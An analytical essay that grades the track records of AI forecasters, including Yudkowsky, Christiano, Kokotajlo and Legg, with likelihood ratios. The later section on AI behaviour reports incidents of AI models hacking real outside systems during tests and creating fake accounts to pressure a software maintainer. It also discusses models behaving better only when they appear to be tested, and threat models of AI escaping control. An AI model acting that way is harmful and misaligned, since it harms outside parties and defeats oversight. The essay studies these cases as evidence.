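Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson gave probabilities for most of their predictions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the debate about fifteen years later and compares how surprised each man's readers would have been by what happened. The table shows five of the questions from that review.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer so far |
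|---|---|---|---|
| Will Cyc, a hand-written database of facts, lead to AI? | No | It is promising | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Increasingly | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one system help others? | Rarely | Often | Hanson |
| Are algorithms much more important than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

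The forecast in the last row is probably Yudkowsky's worst. He estimated that a mind about as intelligent as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. Since 2012, AI has advanced largely because developers have used far more computing power. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall, but accepts that a reader could reasonably call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson.

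Hanson's three-to-two lead depends on counting two related wins separately. AI systems can share both knowledge and improvements mainly because the field settled on one kind of design, neural networks, so those two wins have a common cause. If every row has a likelihood ratio of 3, the evidence favors Hanson by 3 to 1 when the two wins count separately, and favors neither him nor Yudkowsky when they count as one.

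People who weigh the questions differently reach the opposite verdict. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in comments on Jotto999's post, thought Yudkowsky's view had held up better overall than Hanson's. Hanson had suggested that human-level AI might be 300 years away, which Christiano called crazy. But Christiano also thought the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less plausible than it had in 2008, because leading projects had become billion-dollar efforts.

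Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed about the nine people. He pointed out in the same discussion that OpenAI had only about 30 employees when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later another reader counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, which was tested more clearly than most of the debate's other claims.

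Large language models also give each side some support. As a commenter on Jotto999's post noted, Hanson had predicted that AI would be able to use Cyc well before it could use ordinary human writing, and the reverse happened. He had also dismissed as fantasy the idea that feeding raw data into the right design could produce human-level intelligence. That favours Yudkowsky, who expected general methods to beat hand-written knowledge. But the models needed enormous amounts of data and computing power, and several companies built similar ones at about the same time, which fits Hanson's view better.

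The case of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in March 2016, is even harder to score. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) drew lessons from how the program seemed to play evenly matched games and then win them. He wrote the piece after the second game and later added a note that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth had partly invalidated it.

A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and overtook the original within days. Yudkowsky argued that this showed how quickly a simple, general method could surpass accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that a general AI might need many such tools. If rapid progress at Go had a 60% chance on Yudkowsky's theory and 40% on Hanson's, it would favour Yudkowsky's by only 1.5 to 1. Yudkowsky admits that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and that he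 lost money betting against the speed of its progress. So the result counts against his forecasting record, even though it may fit his theory better than Hanson's.

### The Olympiad bet

The bet with Christiano is the best test in the record, because both men stated probabilities in advance. In 2021 they were arguing about whether AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly, and they looked for questions they disagreed on. They settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave this 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and Christiano recorded it as 16% after giving him the chance to raise it.

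In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's system worked under the same time limits as the students and without tools or internet access, according to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had promised to concede if there was a credible public announcement, and he did.

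The likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08 = 2. Someone who had considered the two men equally good judges of AI should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on this evidence alone. If no AI had won, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Christiano worked out both figures beforehand, but warned that neither man had thought about the question for long, so it would also be reasonable not to update much.

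Whether this was a contrarian win depends on who represents the consensus. The next table compares Yudkowsky's 16% with other forecasts, including those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A ratio below 1 means the other forecast did better.

| Other forecast | Chance of gold | Ratio for Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 7.0 |
| Christiano | 8% | 2.0 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 1.9 |
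| A reader of Christiano's post | 30% | 0.5 |
| Prediction market, early in the bet | 40–58% | 0.3–0.4 |

The comparison is rough, because the forecasts had different dates and slightly different terms. The market also used play money and had few traders, and one of them alone pushed the price from 58% to 40%. But another reader of Christiano's post thought most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Christiano said he would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the more unusual view.

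Luck played a part too. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the systems solved happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. If the exam had been slightly different, the systems could have missed the medal and Yudkowsky could have lost the bet. AI has since gone far beyond Olympiad problems, so a slightly later deadline would have removed any doubt.

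The bet is also weak evidence about sudden takeovers. Christiano thought a gold medal should raise his probability of a very fast transition from 30% to 50%, but described the question as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky had looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a really surprising prediction, but found nothing that would resolve in time.

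Yudkowsky lost an earlier bet to John, the friend who questioned his footnote about Japan, because AI improved faster than Yudkowsky had expected. This may be the same bet as the one on AlphaGo, in which case they count as one loss. The terms aren't public, but if the odds were even and Yudkowsky was 75% confident, the loss has a ratio of 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 and exactly cancels the Olympiad win.

His other bets add little evidence. A commenter on Jotto999's post found two losses and no wins for him in LessWrong's *Bets Registry*. One was the bet on the Higgs boson. In the other, he risked $5 to win $100, so he needed less than a 5% chance of winning to break even, and the loss is hardly evidence of anything. Another commenter, an admirer, happened to remember that he had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its lowest point of the year. The timing was impressive, but this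 was a single purchase.

### The quarrel over Metaculus

In April 2022 the Metaculus forecast date for an early form of general AI moved about five years closer. Yudkowsky commented that being a slightly better reasoner means watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether predicting what Metaculus would forecast in three years would give a saner estimate than its current forecast. In May the date moved again after DeepMind released Gato, a single system that could hold a conversation and play video games. Yudkowsky said he hadn't changed his own view in response.

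Yudkowsky's complaint rests on a sound principle. Good forecasters should already account for any evidence they expect to see, so nobody should be able to predict which way their forecasts will move on average. But to show that he had done better, he needed to have published his own forecast.

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* says that a forecasting record should consist of forecasts that were public in advance, clear enough that people agree on whether they came true, stated as probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck or selection. Yudkowsky had declined to give dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. He feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions and that publishing them might harm people's mental health, though he conceded that his behavior suggested a median well before 2050.

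Kokotajlo thought Jotto999 had exaggerated, because Yudkowsky had never literally claimed to have a great forecasting record. Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Yudkowsky replied that his remark in April had implicitly predicted another large move within three years, and that the move in May had proved him right.

A reader answered that almost anyone would have made Yudkowsky's prediction, since the forecast was so volatile. The reader gave an 80% chance that the date would move five years closer within three years and an 85% chance that it would move five years further away. Both happened within months, as the date went from 2036 to 2043 and then back to 2038. If an ordinary forecaster would have given Yudkowsky's prediction 80%, its success has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.8 = 1.25.

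The forecasters also had a better excuse than Yudkowsky acknowledged. One of them explained in the comments that the question required a single system to do several unrelated things. He had doubted that anyone would bother to build one, so he learned something from Gato about what developers were interested in as well as what AI could do.

One of Yudkowsky's allies fairly complained that people who reject his successes because he never stated them as probabilities can't consistently accept Garfinkel's list of failures, since most of those weren't stated as probabilities either.

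### Direction, confidence and catastrophe

Yudkowsky's record gives good reason to take seriously his view of what matters. He recognised the importance of AI when few others did, and he was right about Cyc. His errors have gone in both directions. His forecasts in 1999 and 2001 were far too early, but AI later exceeded his expectations at Go and in his bet with John.

Even commenters who defended Yudkowsky against Garfinkel said that he tends to be overconfident. A listener could correct for the overconfidence of forecaster C from earlier by checking outcomes, but the predictions Yudkowsky is nearly certain of have no outcomes yet, so any correction to them is a guess.

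In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Ngo tried one anyway. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the main claims behind his research and Ngo gives them 10%. Ngo would halve the 90% for overconfidence and then give it 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%.

This is double Ngo's own figure. He thought a factor of two rarely changes a decision in such an uncertain field, and that people should care more about whether someone has identified the right considerations.

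Shah replied that the level of confidence can matter a lot. Preventing a pandemic that could end humanity has long-run value only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. A 50% chance of doom from AI halves that value, while 95% divides it by 20 and 99.99% by 10,000. A funder who adopted Yudkowsky's highest figure would give up on almost everything except AI.

His record can't support a figure like that. To go from a 10% chance of catastrophe to 99%, a listener needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 891. That would take almost ten independent wins as strong as the Olympiad bet, each bearing directly on whether AI will kill everyone, which the Olympiad bet doesn't. His failed forecast about nanotechnology doesn't show that he is wrong about AI either. Anyone who shares his near-certainty has to base it on his arguments, and as Garfinkel acknowledges, Yudkowsky has never asked people to defer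 to him.

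## The records of other forecasters who warn about AI

Some other people who warn about AI have made much more specific forecasts than Yudkowsky, and several of those forecasts have now been graded. They cover how capable AI will become, how AI systems will behave, and whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Most of the resolved forecasts are about capability.

### Kokotajlo's essay about 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about how AI might develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. For each year, he described what seemed the most plausible continuation of the story so far, but he didn't expect every detail to come true.

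*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) picks out 35 claims about the first three years and grades them on the scale that Arb Research used for Asimov.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post gives totals of 8 and 6 for the last two columns, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) Just over half of the claims were right, and the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. However, the grader spent only about an hour grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

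People disagree about some of the grades. The grader was impressed by the claim that the models of 2024 would not be substantially bigger than those of 2023. Collier (2026) counts it as a miss in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, because companies did train some bigger ones. The grader considered the claim that the hype would begin to fade in 2024 one of the worst, but a reader thought it was "completely on the money".

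Collier went through the essay with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had expected AI companies to earn enough by 2023 to recover their training costs, and the United States and China to fight over computer chips. He had also expected AI systems to write notes to themselves before answering, to work in teams, and to become useful assistants by 2026. All of this happened, although the chip dispute came two years earlier than he predicted. But he overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories, and he wrongly expected developers to train AI agents on video games. His biggest miss was AI propaganda, which he thought would be so effective that political groups would split into separate internets.

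Nobody recorded what experts in 2021 thought of these 35 claims, so the claims can't have a relative score. The best available comparison is from 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought then that there was a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. Kokotajlo clearly expected faster progress than they did.

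Kokotajlo's hit rate alone isn't remarkable. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by investors, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts and found 33 right (48%), 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Kokotajlo got 54% right, though he was looking up to three years ahead. Many of his hits also depend on one belief, that companies would keep building larger language models and that this would keep working. If the correlation between his claims is only 0.2, all 35 together provide less evidence than five independent claims would. Kokotajlo says that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

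### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) presents a more alarming scenario. AI takes over coding and then AI research, and during 2027 it becomes superintelligent and able to seize control from humanity. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each of 15 numerical predictions, the team calculated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, so the actual gain was about a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Overall, the team put the pace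 at about 65% of the scenario's. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but the team preferred to average by category because seven of them are about computing power.

By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the rise may come from the team dropping its predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, including the one about SWE-bench. The team's largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, and it wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure. Perhaps it should have, but forecasters seldom question a measure when the results show they were right. The scenario was also wrong that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026 and that the leading American company would be secure against sophisticated criminals. An unaffiliated project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, now gives each prediction its own page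 with evidence for and against, which makes the grades easier to check.

The team's forecasts have changed a lot since the scenario came out, moving later during 2025 and then earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given progress this fast less than a 4% chance.

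If METR's estimate is correct, it is a win for the 2025 scenario and a serious loss for the same team's August 2026 model. A fair record includes both, because otherwise a team that publishes a fast scenario and a slower median can cite whichever turns out to be closer. METR's figure is an estimate rather than an outcome, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

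FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, has looked back on its disagreement with the AI 2027 scenario. In 2025, five of its forecasters studied the AI 2027 team's models and predicted slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The AI 2027 team then moved towards FutureSearch's view, but later returned to its own. FutureSearch now says that many of the scenario's details seem "scarily close" to reality.

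### Shane Legg's date

Shane Legg has predicted roughly the same date for human-level AI since before he co-founded DeepMind. On December 31, 2011, he gave his forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or most likely year, of 2025. A log-normal distribution allows for very long delays but not for arrival before the starting date, because the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve.

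These two numbers determine the whole forecast. If the wait starts on the day he wrote, its mean is about 16 years and its mode about 13. The spread σ of a log-normal distribution satisfies

mean / mode = e^(3σ²/2),

which makes σ about 0.37 and the median wait about 15 years. Legg was therefore giving roughly a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026, 74% by the end of 2030 and 90% by about 2036. A forecast this spread out can't fail just because 2028 passes without human-level AI.

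The result depends on what counts as human level. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg now separates minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later. Anyone scoring the 2011 forecast should decide which of the two it referred to before either arrives.

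In 2011 Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learned rather than programmed. Nothing that clearly fitted this description existed by the end of 2019, so he was too optimistic, though DeepMind's Gato came much closer in 2022.

Legg's main forecast could still become a very strong win. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, while Legg's distribution implies a 74% chance of human-level AI by then. If the two questions had the same answer, the arrival of human-level AI by 2030 would favour Legg by 74 to 1, and its absence would favour the superforecasters by about 4 to 1. The questions aren't quite the same, since human-level AI could exist without Bostrom saying so.

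### Forecasters who expected slower progress

Benjamin Todd argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares his forecasts and other people's with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
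| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The first two rows are mathematics and programming tests. Todd's forecasts for them were higher than most other people's, so typical forecasters did even worse.

The last row comes from a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. The median researcher gave a 50% chance by 2054, which implies only about 4% by September 2026 if they thought AI was equally likely to solve such a problem in any year. Todd's forecast was no better, at 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who did predict the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

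Robin Hanson based his prediction of slow progress on asking AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human level in 20 years. Melanie Mitchell, who studied analogies, said 5%, a rate at which reaching human level would take about 400 years in total. In 2022 Paul Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten of the letter puzzles Mitchell used in her research, and he reported in the comments on Jotto999's post that it solved nine.

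People who expected fast progress have made wrong forecasts too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found in August that only one of five settled forecasts had come true, about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. In the four that failed, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists, Anthropic's Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce.

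The ledger and Todd give opposite impressions because the ledger collects the loudest claims, while Todd mostly looks at panels and surveys. Both can be right if typical forecasters expected progress too late and the boldest expected it too early. Todd thinks that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Some cautious predictions also did well. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been much. Respondents to a forecasting survey for 2025 predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench by December, but the best score was 81%. On most questions with explicit numbers, though, the people who expected faster progress were closer.

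### How AI systems behave

Predictions about behaviour are fewer and vaguer. In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo wrote that the AIs of 2024 "don't do any clever deceptions of humans". He expected that in 2025 researchers would set up situations in which an AI could benefit from treachery, and that people would argue about what the results meant. Collier says this certainly happened a lot.

*AI 2027* predicted that AI systems would lie in a few staged demonstrations, and that training them to code well would also make them good hackers. It also predicted that by late 2025, ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Its authors accept that Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" may be a counterexample, although users had partly provoked it.

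More serious incidents came in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

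The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a test with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

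Several theories of AI behaviour allow for a model attacking the wrong computer when someone asks it to hack and leaves it connected to the internet, so the break-ins alone don't favour one theory over another. The details of the break-ins are more useful for distinguishing between theories. The table compares three explanations, using made-up probabilities and treating the two findings as independent.

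| Explanation | Chance that attacks continue when the target is real | Chance that testers find no concealment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 10% | 90% | 33% | 10% |
| Recklessness | 60% | 90% | 33% | 62% |
| Hidden goals | 60% | 40% | 33% | 28% |

The replay is strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding, but it doesn't help distinguish recklessness from hidden goals. The lack of concealment in Anthropic's four cases favours recklessness, though a model that was good at concealment might also leave no sign of it.

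People who warn about AI deserve some credit, because they have long said that training can produce behaviour its designers don't want. *AI 2027*, for instance, says that training gives models "drives" towards things such as effectiveness, but it also says that this was already true at the time of writing and was easy to predict. An engineer with no fear of extinction could also have expected a system rewarded for finishing tasks to ignore signs that it should stop. Of the graded predictions in *AI 2027*, those about hacking are closest to the incidents, but they cover what AI could do, not whether it would attack strangers.

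### From capability and behaviour to catastrophe

How much these results should change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on why they doubted it. Suppose a catastrophe requires AI to become far more capable than people, to pursue goals its makers didn't intend, and to escape their control. Someone who gives each step a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened starts with a 2.7% estimate of catastrophe. If the first two steps happen, that estimate rises to 30%. If someone instead gives the steps 90%, 90% and 1%, their estimate starts at 0.8% and rises only to 1%.

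The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study seem to fall somewhere in between. They already expected powerful AI by 2100, but they relied heavily on slow change. They gave a 0.12% chance of a catastrophe by then, but a 30% chance of extinction or other very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. If faster progress brought a tenth of that 30% forward to before 2100, the result would be 3%. Not all of these outcomes would be existential catastrophes, but a sceptic whose low estimate depends on slow progress should now raise it.

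The incidents should also count as evidence for these sceptics, by their own standard. They said in 2023 that theoretical arguments rarely persuaded them but that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would. The institute gives the example of a sceptic whose estimate would rise from 1% to 3.4% if the answer to a good test question were yes. That is a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, which would raise the sceptics' median estimate from 0.12% to about 0.4%. The incidents of 2026 are a weaker demonstration than the one the institute asked about, because no model copied itself or avoided shutdown.

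Kokotajlo's accuracy about AI's capabilities does not show that he is probably right about extinction. He says he made his correct predictions by extrapolating trends and asking what developers would obviously try next, and neither method depends on a theory about what goals AI systems will have. Many people who are much less worried also expected fast progress, and in the tournament, accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about risk. The heads of AI companies, who are still building the technology, were among the most accurate about how fast it would progress.

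The warners' misses are the best argument against treating their record as evidence of catastrophe. Kokotajlo and his colleagues were wrong about propaganda, China's response, security at the leading companies and public concern. These all depend on how people and institutions react to AI, and so does the chance of catastrophe. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* found Kokotajlo's technical claims more accurate than his claims about society. The propaganda forecast was itself a warning about harm, though Kokotajlo replied to Collier that the effect might be as large as he predicted without anyone realising it. Other warnings have failed more clearly. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that AI would cause a disaster that year with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, and judges it likely false.

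A sceptic can add that the incidents show that problems are discovered while they are still small enough to fix. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often.

The best counterargument is that nobody can yet tell whether the problem is going away. The newer models' outputs also mentioned being tested more often, so their behavior may have improved only when a situation looks like a test. Learning from mistakes works as long as the mistakes are survivable, and faster progress than most experts expected leaves less time to learn. The people who expected such fast progress also expected this shortage of time, so their record supports that part of their warning.

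Some forecasts of catastrophe will resolve soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, who once thought Yudkowsky too confident about sudden change, now sees a potential takeover by AI within six to 12 months. If he gave this a 10% chance and a sceptic gave it 0.1%, a year without a takeover would favour the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only 1.11 (0.999 to 0.9). The ratio would reach two to one only after seven such years, with the same forecasts each time.
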